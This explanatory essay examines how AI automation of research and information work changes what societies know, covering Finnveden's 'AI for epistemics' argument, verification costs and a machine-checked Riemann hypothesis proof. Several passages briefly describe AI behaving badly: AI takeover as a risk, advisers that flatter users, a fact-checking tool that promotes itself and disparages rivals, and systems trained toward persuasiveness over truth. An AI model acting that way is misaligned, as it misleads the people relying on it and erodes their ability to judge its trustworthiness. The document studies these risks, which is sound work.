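# How Automating Research, Forecasting and Information Production Changes What a Society Knows

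## What a society's epistemic processes are and which parts AI now does

An epistemic process is any organised way in which a society finds, checks, predicts or passes on what it believes to be true. Examples include scientific research, court hearings, weather forecasting, census-taking, journalism and encyclopedia editing. Some people who study the effects of AI use the term. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, applies it to the ways in which new facts, research, forecasts and information of all kinds come about and spread. People used to do nearly all of this work, with help from instruments and later computers, but AI systems now do a growing share of it.

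### From tide gauge to decision

London lies on a tidal river, and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, closes when high water threatens the city. Because the sea is rising, the barrier will eventually need to be upgraded or replaced. The government has to decide when to do this and how high to build, and officials cannot work out either by looking at the river.

The work starts with measurement. Tide gauges record the height of the water year after year, and researchers combine the readings into sea-level records. University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) ranks these records among the longest in the UK. The next step is analysis. The Southampton team analysed the records and found that the rise is accelerating and that extreme water levels are becoming more frequent. Other people then check the work. The ten-year review of the estuary's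 flood plan had an advisory group for this, chaired by Baroness Brown.

Forecasters use the findings to predict future conditions. According to the review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), sea levels that now occur once a century will probably occur every year by 2100. Modellers also simulate many combinations of tide, storm surge and river flow to estimate the range of how often the barrier will have to close. If it closes more than about 50 times a year on average, too little time is left for maintenance.

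A public report communicates the results. The government page *Taking an adaptive approach* lists the review's main findings, including that the plan benefits 1.42 million people and 586,000 homes and that the defences are deteriorating faster because of climate change. The last step is for officials to decide what to do. *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes their seven options for the end of the century, and whichever they choose has to be working by 2070 on current projections. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* says they have brought the deadline for choosing forward from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval.

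A minister who reads "choose by 2040" relies on a projection, which relies on a sea-level record, which relies on the people who maintained the gauges. A claim's provenance is the record of where it came from and what it rests on. Good provenance lets a sceptic trace the deadline back to the gauges and look for weak steps, instead of having to accept or reject the date without checking it.

### Relying on other people's word

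Nobody in that chain could redo all of the work. The minister cannot recalibrate a tide gauge, and the person who can may not know how to cost a new barrier. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), an influential account of this predicament by the philosopher John Hardwig, begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, since there is too much evidence and a lot of it takes long training to understand.

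In Hardwig's analysis, person A has evidence for a claim. Person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argued that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could not understand A's evidence on seeing it. B can also ask a third person, C, which experts are good, as a patient might ask one doctor about another, but B is then relying on C as an expert too. The chain has to end with someone who has the evidence, or the beliefs that depend on it are unsupported.

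Hardwig added that people who insist on working everything out for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. That seems right for most subjects, but choosing which expert to trust is hard. Hardwig conceded that a patient would generally have to know what doctors know to tell whether a doctor is incompetent, and he left open what a patient should do when two doctors disagree. Societies rely on substitutes for personal checking, such as degrees and licences, journals, track records, a newspaper's reputation and the legal independence of a statistics office. These are evidence about who has probably done the work properly rather than about the subject itself, such as the level of the sea, and they can be misleading.

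In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from Hardwig's point and ask what can justify trust when the expert in the chain is an AI system, which may have got its information from another AI system. Degrees and licences do little to justify trust in such a system.

### Language models, agents and transformative AI

Most of the systems in question are large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to produce and interpret language. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a vast set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Further training makes it follow instructions and answer questions. The parameters end up storing much information about the world, which the model can use without consulting any documents. This is convenient, but an answer that comes from the parameters carries no record of its origin. Chatbots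 that search the web and link to what they find restore some of that record.

An AI agent is an LLM-based system with a goal and the tools to pursue it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers a query, breaks its goal into steps and plans how to reach it, runs several processes at once, looks for its own errors, and can query databases or write and run code. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used an agent called Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two candidates from his own reading and the agent picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his showed any benefit, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are a very small sample, and the account comes from the company that built the tool. Still, the case fairly represents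 how the work is divided at present. The agent quickly supplied good candidates, but laboratory tests were needed to identify them.

Transformative AI means AI able to do almost all the economically relevant work that people can do. Some writers define it by its effects instead. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* explains that the grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, meant AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. If very capable systems spread slowly, they could meet the first definition without meeting the second.

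Present systems meet neither, though they come much closer in some kinds of work than in others. Google DeepMind says leading models outperform human experts on demanding tests of scientific knowledge, and coding agents took barely a year to change how software engineers work. Laboratory work is much further off because automated laboratories are expensive, early in development and suited to only some fields. Reliability over long tasks is also weak. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leads on Co-Scientist, says that one invented claim on page 10 of an output can invalidate the whole thing.

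### Who uses AI, and for what

Many employees in the United States use AI at work, but most of them use it only occasionally. According to Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). A separate study by Gallup and two other organisations found that 28% used it at least once a week (Chalfant, October 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). Frequent users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing.

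Scientists use AI far more. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 of them for Google and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. The scientists estimated that it saves them just under seven hours a week, most of which they spend on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a good deal of time spent checking AI output. The seven-hour figure deserves some caution because it is self-reported and comes from a study by a company that sells AI. The backlog is stronger evidence because Google has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

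In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of requests, the scientist came back to ask for clarification, a check or a revision, and did so more often when the request needed greater expertise. Scientists can also check answers at the bench or in the library without telling ChatGPT, so the other two thirds of answers did not necessarily go unchecked.

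People encounter AI output even when they don't look for it. Marchal and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles.

AI use is uneven across the steps in the flood barrier example. It is heaviest in the study and the report, which involve reading, coding, analysis and writing. In forecasting, specialised models trained on one kind of data, such as weather records, do work that a general LLM does not. People still install the gauges and ministers make the decision.

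### Producing, checking and understanding

Producing a claim and checking it can take very different amounts of time, money and skill. The amount needed to tell whether a claim is right is its checking cost. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) describes what checking a scientific paper requires. The reader has to pick out the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover the author's unstated assumptions, see whether the evidence supports the claims, and judge whether the methods suit the question. An author works out the structure of the argument once, but every reader who wants to check it has to reconstruct that structure from the prose.

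Ma also argues that writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of labour, which roughly filtered what reached reviewers. AI removes much of that effort but has not reduced the effort of checking to the same degree. Ma's argument is about science in general, and the paper does not measure this gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it for one kind of text in *VEX-Bench*. They found that checking AI-written false articles cost 3 to 169 times as much as producing them, even when an AI agent did the checking.

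Reviewers who are short of time check only a sample of a document's claims, and a sample of fixed size becomes less informative as documents grow. If a report makes ten claims, one of them false, a reviewer who checks five at random will miss the error half the time. If the report makes a hundred claims, still with one false, the same number of checks will miss it 95% of the time. If half of all such reports contain the error and half are clean, a pass raises the chance that a ten-claim report is clean from 50% to 67%, but raises it only to 51% for a hundred-claim report. Bańka (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, modelled this effect and confirmed in experiments that surrounding a fixed number of bad claims with good ones can make a document more likely to pass and the pass less informative.

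A claim can also survive every check without anyone understanding why it is true. Hardwig believed that relativity was correct but suspected he could never learn the mathematics needed to see why. That is enough for many purposes, but people who understand a result can do more with it. Flood planners could do little with only a projected number of barrier closures. Because they also know that rising seas will force the barrier to close for ordinary high tides, they can see that higher defences upstream would let more of those tides through and reduce closures.

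Until recently, somebody had usually understood a result before others took it on trust. That has begun to change in mathematics. Google DeepMind explains that an AI agent can write a proof in a formal language and a computer can then confirm that it is correct, even if nobody has understood it yet. Thang Luong, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

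How hard it is to check a claim depends a good deal on feedback, meaning evidence that shows whether a claim or forecast was right. Feedback can be fast and clear, as with a forecast of tomorrow's high tide, which can be checked by tomorrow night. If a forecaster keeps getting the tides wrong, people will soon notice. Feedback on the height of London's next flood barrier will be slower and more open to dispute. We may not know until late in the century whether the barrier is high enough, and even a hundred years without a flood would not show that the engineers chose the right height, because they might have built it too high and wasted money.

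Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build both points into an economic model with two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and on how long feedback takes to arrive. They note that the first AI products to catch on, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that a person could judge in seconds.

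Catalini and colleagues' conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that verification will still require people. That assumption already fails for proofs that a computer can check. For other work, they distrust using AI to check AI because the two may share blind spots. Some delays also have nothing to do with people. Cells in a laboratory, for example, still take just as long to grow.

How much effort it takes to produce a claim, compared with checking it, differs from field to field, and both amounts are changing. If the effort of producing claims falls much faster than the effort of checking them, errors might accumulate faster than anyone can correct them. But the extra good results might outweigh the extra bad ones, or easier ways of checking might arrive in time.

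## The argument that AI makes the quality of shared beliefs a policy matter

Some researchers think AI will change how people form beliefs so much that governments, funders and AI companies should try to steer the change. Their proposal, which they call "AI for epistemics", is to build AI that helps people find out what is true and to create norms and institutions that lead people to trust AI findings as much as the findings deserve. Lukas Finnveden made a detailed case for it in an August 2024 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

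### The premises

Finnveden starts from the prediction that AI will eventually automate epistemic work, both doing research and explaining the results to other people. He has in mind transformative AI, which he considers plausible within ten years. Many scientists already use AI every day, so this prediction is fairly easy to accept, at least in a weaker form.

Finnveden adds that AI will make analysis cheap to delegate. A human analyst takes years to train and can do one job at a time, but anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of an AI analyst. If developers also learn to train AI that reliably seeks the truth, users will have less reason to fear deception from it than from human advisers. A small charity could then get analysis as good as a ministry's. But people would have less reason to keep their own beliefs accurate once AI was making the important decisions. He also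 expects the science of reasoning to improve, because researchers can control what an AI system has read and run the same problem again with a different method.

The next premise is that many catastrophes would be "unforced errors", mistakes that people would avoid if they understood their situation. Finnveden's main example is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. He says that hardly any people in power want this, but many of them underestimate the risk. His own probability of a takeover, which he doesn't state, would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. (Beliefs are well calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.)

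That estimate is one person's judgement, and he shows no calculation behind it. It assumes that leaders who saw the danger would act on it and could stop each other from running the risk. Finnveden expects a government that took the danger seriously to stop a race between companies at home. He is "decently optimistic" that countries would also stop racing if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. But he concedes that some of the risk comes from races whose participants rate losing as about midway between winning and a takeover. Better beliefs about takeover alone would not remove that part of the risk.

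Finnveden's last premise is that early choices about AI and epistemics may persist. He considers it less solid than the others, but most of the argument's urgency depends on it. If those choices made no lasting difference, a society could wait for better AI to solve the problem.

### What Finnveden wants

One of Finnveden's three goals is for AI findings to spread widely and for people to trust them to the right degree. This would require developers to show how an AI system reached a result, and governments not to suppress unwelcome results. He would also like a non-partisan agency to use AI to inform government decisions, or to check whether other AI systems in government are truth-seeking. He would model it on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which the US Congress set up in the 1970s to depend less on the president's budget office. He cites a survey in which more than 30 economists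 agreed that the CBO had issued credible forecasts for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed.

Most citizens will never be able to examine an AI system themselves, just as Hardwig's patient could not examine a doctor's competence. Finnveden proposes that many technically skilled institutions, with different political affiliations, check the same systems. A conservative and a socialist could then each rely on a checker they already trusted.

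Finnveden's goal for AI as a communicator is to make it easy for AI to spread true information and harder for it to persuade people of falsehoods. Developers would publish the principles that guide their systems' answers. Independent evaluators would report how often a system makes false statements, whether it tells different audiences contradictory things, and whether it gives evasive answers when its developer has money at stake. They could also test people's knowledge of a topic after those people had discussed related matters with an AI system. If they did worse than others, the system would probably be misleading them even if each of its sentences was true. Finnveden also suggests some laws, though he worries that governments could use them for political ends.

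The remaining goal is AI whose epistemic capability is high relative to its other abilities. Epistemic capability is a system's ability to reach true, well-calibrated beliefs and to help people reach them. Finnveden wants AI to be better at persuading people of true things than of things in general. He also wants people to have access to what a system has learned. An AI system trained to predict share prices might develop insights into the economy, but its developers would see only the predicted prices. Finally, he tentatively wants AI to be better at understanding the world relative to building new technology, because new technology can cause accidents or be misused.

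He gives four reasons for thinking that understanding and building are different enough to advance separately, and the Thames Barrier can illustrate them.

- **Feedback.** Engineers can soon see on a test bench whether a new gate motor works, but feedback on the 2040 deadline will take decades.
- **Mathematics.** Precise models are usually easier to make, and more useful, for a motor than for a planning decision.
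- **Specialisation.** The motor's designers can ignore most of the outside world, while the planners have to combine messy evidence about climate, construction and where people will live.
- **Politics.** Few voters have views about the motor, but the deadline affects budgets and homes, so planners have to correct for political bias.

Finnveden accepts exceptions to all four. Forecasting tides, for instance, is a case of understanding, yet it has excellent equations and fast feedback. The list also gives him reason to worry, because developers can train AI most easily where feedback is quick and clear. Building will therefore tend to get ahead of understanding unless somebody makes a deliberate effort to prevent it.

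### Would early choices last?

Finnveden gives several reasons to expect a society's later beliefs to depend on its earlier ones, some stronger than others. The first is that politics and self-interest already make people's beliefs worse than the available evidence allows. Those pressures won't disappear when AI improves. This is a reason to expect trouble, but it gives little support for path dependence, since a constant pressure could lead a society to the same beliefs wherever it started.

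Finnveden's argument from feedback loops is more relevant. People often accept the truth when it is clear, but people with poor methods have trouble telling which methods are better. He adds that ambiguity lets people believe what they prefer while still thinking of themselves as truth-seekers. *Project ideas*, his earlier list of possible work in this area, warned that a bad enough situation might not correct itself, because people might no longer have the judgement to get out of it.

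He also argues that people expect a good new method to confirm their beliefs, so they may support it until they find out that it doesn't. Two political parties might agree to create a forecasting agency before either knew what it would say about their budgets. After the first forecast, the party that came off worse would have a reason to object. This pattern seems too typical of people to dismiss, and it gives governments a practical reason to choose their methods early.

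The rest of Finnveden's case is about who gets good AI advice and when. AI companies might keep working to make their systems good forecasters and strategic analysts, or they might use them almost entirely for technical research. He can imagine both, but admits that this may only reflect his ignorance. Very capable systems should be easy to turn to epistemic work later, so he doesn't expect neglect to do permanent damage, but he worries that the delay could lead to mistakes around the time transformative AI arrives. He would also like companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

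Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) argues that both good and bad conditions for forming beliefs can sustain themselves through feedback loops. People with good information and reasoning tools find it easier to recognise even better ones, as happened in the Scientific Revolution. Cults, by contrast, often require members to cut off friends and relatives who question the group, and Scientology treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. AI adds new loops. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can carry over, and the way early systems behave shapes what users expect and will pay for.

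Forethought also describes opposing forces. Spreading falsehoods widely takes accomplices, and more of them may refuse as the lies get worse. People who have been fooled become warier and invent new ways of checking. Improvement is also limited, because liars become subtler and people stop guarding against problems they no longer see. Forethought expects AI to weaken these forces by replacing human accomplices with cheap labour and by changing things faster than people can adapt. It concludes that epistemic processes could well become much better or much worse than they have ever been.

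The historical evidence for this is mixed. Cults show that a group can get stuck in its beliefs, but this usually happens inside societies where most people remain sceptical. Forethought's examples of propaganda states, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, both ended, although it took a world war to end the first and about seventy years for the second to collapse. The conclusion depends on how strong the opposing forces are, which Forethought doesn't measure.

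An invented example shows why. Suppose that a large population has a choice of two AI tools, one reliable and one unreliable, and that everyone chooses again each year. A few people test both tools and pick the reliable one. Everyone else asks three people at random and copies the majority. If *x* is the share of the population now using the reliable tool, the chance that at least two of the three use it is 3*x*² − 2*x*³. If *c* is the share who test the tools, then next year's share of reliable users is:

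*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³)

When 5% of people test, the outcome depends on how many start with the reliable tool. If half the population does, its share grows until everyone uses it. If 40% do, its share shrinks to about 6% and stays there. The starting share that divides these two stable outcomes is about 44%. When 20% of people test, the only stable outcome is that everyone uses the reliable tool, and a low starting share only delays it. Even if just 10% start with the tool, more than half the population uses it by the fifth year. The change from two stable outcomes to one comes when about one person in nine tests.

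Real testers make mistakes, and real people don't choose their advisers at random, so the figure of one in nine applies only to this example. But it is plausible that early choices matter most where people copy each other and few can check the advice. A bad AI coding tool should not last long, because programmers can usually see whether its code runs, but a bad adviser on foreign policy might, because its advice is harder to check.

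### Tools that few people can test

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) considers what will happen when AI does much of the work of building such tools. In 2024, the main obstacle to a good tool was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026, Forethought believed that developers could already build several useful applications but hadn't. Forethought expects that as AI takes over more of the development, progress will be limited mainly by computing power, people's willingness to use the right tools, and the difficulty of telling whether a tool is any good.

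The last of these could lead to epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers beliefs away from the truth and nobody detects it. To improve a tool, developers need some signal of quality. Forecasting provides one, because events show who was right. For an AI system meant to clarify difficult concepts, developers might instead ask people which explanations they find helpful and train the system to produce more like them. People are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified something or only feels satisfying, so the training could reward persuasiveness, making the system more convincing without making it more accurate. This could happen even if the system has no hidden aim. Using a second AI system as the judge may not help, since its errors could get passed on and grow.

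Trust lock-in occurs when wide use sustains trust in a tool or source that does not deserve it. For example, a mediocre fact-checking tool might arrive before its rivals and attract many users. Other people would take its popularity as a sign of quality, and the tool might recommend itself and disparage the alternatives. In the invented example, trust lock-in is the outcome in which the reliable tool is stuck at 6%. Some people know it is better, but most never switch. Epistemic misalignment is more like the case in which nobody can test quality, so popularity carries no information about it.

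It is hard to say how common lock-in would be. Google displaced search engines that had a head start, but users could compare results in seconds. Forethought worries most about tools that judge what counts as misinformation, which are harder to compare and would have enormous influence if trusted. It wants such tools to be open to inspection, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. It also favours getting early versions into use, which seems to invite the lock-in it fears. It argues that some tool will come first anyway, and that it shouldn't be one built by people who don't care about lock-in.

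In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are more hopeful about AI's effects on reasoning, although they expect much faster change. They argue that AI that can do research could bring a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, while people and institutions would not speed up nearly as much. To illustrate this, they imagine the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

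They call the effects on individual and collective reasoning "epistemic disruption" and think it will probably be positive overall. The dangers they list include AI that can argue skilfully for any falsehood, and ideologies that AI has optimised to spread. But they also worry that people will believe too little. Someone who knows that AI can make a good case for anything may stop listening to arguments, including sound ones. They suggest the biggest risk may be that AI discovers something important and society doesn't take it seriously.

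Their optimism rests partly on the assumption that users will prefer honest and reliable models, so competition in an open market will favour them. That works only if users can tell which models are honest. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* points to two ways it could fail. AI advisers may tell people what they want to hear, and developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their systems might raise about AI development. A flattering adviser can be more pleasant to use than an honest one, and users may not notice the difference for years.

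### Philosophy and strategy

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, doubts that AI progress will help much where help is most needed. Dai thinks AI speeds up fields where feedback is easy to get, such as mathematics and coding, and leaves philosophy and long-range strategy behind. A comment under *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* attributes this gap to how AI learns. Current systems need far more data than people do, and compensate by training on huge amounts very quickly. That works for games and code, but there is no comparable supply of philosophical questions with known answers.

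Dai also thinks AI companies are poorly placed to fix this. Their alignment teams, which try to make AI systems act as people intend, have almost no professional philosophers to advise them. Dai compares this to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists.

Finnveden could accept most of this, because it resembles his own account of why understanding and building differ. To address the gap, he proposes that researchers have AI break long arguments into pieces small enough for people to check. They could also study which kinds of argument lead people to the truth on questions that events will settle within a year, then apply the lessons to questions with no early answer. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* is more confident. It maps out the tasks involved in such work, finds them all feasible as software projects, and suggests that people who doubt AI's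 strategic abilities may be overrating their own.

These replies offer approaches to try, but an approach that works for forecasting next year's elections may not work for questions about consciousness or ethics, which no event will ever settle. Dai's objection therefore casts doubt on the means but not the goal. The comment on learning raises another difficulty. If AI can reason well about such subjects only by learning from as little data as people do, giving it that ability might make it much more capable in general, including in dangerous ways.

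Dai nevertheless sees a large potential benefit. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Dai's suggestion that AI systems with enough strategic competence might realise that it is too dangerous for AI to keep building better AI, and might help people arrange a pause.

### Whether companies will do the work anyway

Another objection is that specialised projects will soon be irrelevant. The "bitter lesson" in AI research is that general methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. A team might spend two years teaching a system to forecast as experts do, and the next general model might forecast better without that training. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build agents that can work for long periods and use ordinary software, and those agents will be better researchers as a side effect.

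Finnveden shares the worry and uses it to choose projects. He would avoid anything that industry already has good reason to do and favor work that becomes more useful as computing power grows, such as getting AI to write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions. He thinks even projects that don't last could train people, or show governments and AI companies what will soon be possible. He is less sure about demonstrations, because he doesn't know what changes decision-makers' expectations. Human forecasting tournaments never caught on widely, but he expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because the AI field already measures its systems with numbers.

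Forethought observed that useful tools remained unbuilt in 2026, which is some evidence that companies will not build everything useful unprompted. But it also predicts that AI will soon make tools quick to build, which weakens the case for building them now, since AI could later write the same software in an afternoon. Forethought therefore puts more weight on slow work that extra AI labour may not speed up much, such as collecting examples of wise human decisions or recording how researchers discuss a problem.

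Finnveden argues against leaving these problems entirely to future AI, because nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyse them before it can cause them. He still considers the option of leaving them to AI one of the best arguments against working on such questions today.

### How fast institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. They do not expect its effects on society to come as quickly, because they think those effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from disruption.

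Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where some people predict that AI will rapidly cure nearly all diseases and others reply that it can't, because clinical trials take years. They agree that trials are the bottleneck but ask how to make drug testing faster, for example through computer simulation and different regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, shows why caution can be reasonable. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

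Kapoor and colleagues also provide some evidence for Dai's complaint. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, the case for path dependence is weaker. People would have more time to notice bad tools and replace them, and the self-correcting forces that Forethought expects AI to outrun might keep up. But institutions don't slow everything equally. A hospital has to approve a diagnostic tool before its doctors use it, but people can ask a chatbot about a medical symptom or an election without anyone's approval. Habits of finding information could therefore change much sooner than medicine or government does, and Finnveden and Forethought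 are concerned about those habits.

The two camps also differ over what to do. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. RAND (2026) also proposes resilience as the main goal of AI policy, and defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* prefers it to restrictions on what AI companies may release. On this approach, someone who expects AI tools to mislead people sometimes would put less effort into perfecting the tools and more into making sure society can recover from the mistakes.

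Resilience depends partly on good information, though, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes imaginary crises that 30 experts worked through in 2025. In one, British banking apps fail, false reports and fake videos spread, and people queue to withdraw their cash because they don't know what to believe. Seger also gives a real example. Officials were slow to release information about an attack in Southport, in north-west England, and made-up stories about the attacker's identity spread before the 2024 riots. A better AI fact-checker could have flagged the stories as unsupported, but it could not have identified the attacker until the authorities did.

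## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by machine before people understood it

Mathematicians can sometimes settle whether a claim is true without waiting for events or trusting an expert. In formal verification, a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from stated axioms. In November 2026 this let mathematicians confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, their most famous open problem, within a day, although none of them could yet explain why the proof worked.

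Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is defined on complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). It states that every number at which the function equals zero, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out, and the hypothesis implies that the number of primes below any given point stays very close to a known estimate.

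### Six weeks with Claude

Levent Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. His account of the work lists 20 dated steps between 6 October and 16 November, according to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians regarded as a step towards the full hypothesis.

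Alpöge chose the direction. He started from a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov's method uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. For a sum of length *X*, Claude's answer was √*X*. In a letter quoted on the blog thezvi, Alpöge wrote that he thought this one line would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

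The breakthrough came on 15 November, when forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. Alpöge announced it on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, in a four-page note on his website. He published 17,374,215 lines of code in the language Lean, in 175,187 files, rather than a paper. His claim that a written version ran to more than 250,000 unreadable pages was a joke, as he admitted three days later, but many news outlets repeated the figure. The code was real, though Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he conceded it was "full of garbage".

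On 21 November the two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

### What the computers checked

When someone writes a proof in Lean, a large part of the software fills in routine details and translates the result into a very simple logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation step by step. For example, if earlier steps have established P and that P implies Q, the kernel will accept Q. If they haven't established that P implies Q, the kernel will reject the step, however plausible Q may be.

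*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel works the same way regardless of who wrote the proof or how untidy it is. Claude could have tried thousands of bad arguments first, since the kernel only has to check the one that Alpöge released. A proof that passes has no gaps or false steps, but passing doesn't show that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis.

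People have to check that themselves. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for anyone who thinks they have proved something, warns that it is easy to write a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis. A user can even redefine the natural numbers, so that a theorem looks familiar but is about something else. Alpöge avoided these problems by using a definition that was already in Mathlib. In words, it takes any complex number at which the zeta function is zero, leaves out −2, −4, −6 and so on, leaves out the number 1, and asserts that the real part is 1/2. (The function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign it one, so the definition excludes that point.)

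Mathlib's maintainers had checked this definition long before Alpöge needed it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project behind it, which proved a classic theorem about primes using the same family of functions. That proof would have been difficult if the definitions had been wrong. Two comparison tools then confirmed that the five main theorems in Alpöge's library matched the intended statements, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Anyone who accepts the result still has to trust the people who read the definition, but it is short enough for any number theorist to read.

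A proof also depends on its axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Users can add their own axioms, including false ones. Somebody could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, prove it in one line and compile the code without an error. They could also use the command "sorry" to skip a hard step. Lean can expose both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including any buried deep in the code.

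Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who published a log of the checks, found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One of them lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The audit rules out a hidden assumption, but it can't show that the standard axioms never contradict each other. Ordinary mathematics uses very similar assumptions, so a contradiction among these axioms would undermine much more than this proof.

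The checking software could still be faulty. Lean has had bugs, and an AI system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something might find one by accident. The verifiers therefore ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. A checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A third, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 files, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps. Con-leche also has a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann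 Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

Lean code is also a computer program, so malicious code hidden in it could in principle interfere with the check. To prevent this, the verifiers exported the proof as a data file of about 61.6 gigabytes, which cannot run code, and gave that file to the checkers. An independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection produced an identical file, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

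For the theorem to be unproved, several programs would have to fail in the same direction at once, or many specialists would have to have misread a short definition. A sceptic could still doubt the hardware, or the software that checked con-leche's own correctness proof, but few scientific claims of any kind have evidence this strong. Most AI output takes longer to check than to produce, but nanoda checked this proof in less than half an hour, after Alpöge and Claude had spent six weeks producing it.

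### What nobody could explain

A mathematician who checks a proof by reading it usually learns why the result is true. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that because the proof had passed the computer's check, it would very likely satisfy him too, but that he did not understand it yet and would have to work through it to do so (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

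Alpöge was in a similar position, and wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. In a footnote, he warned that his summary of Claude's parts, which he had drawn from a machine-written text, "might make zero sense". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

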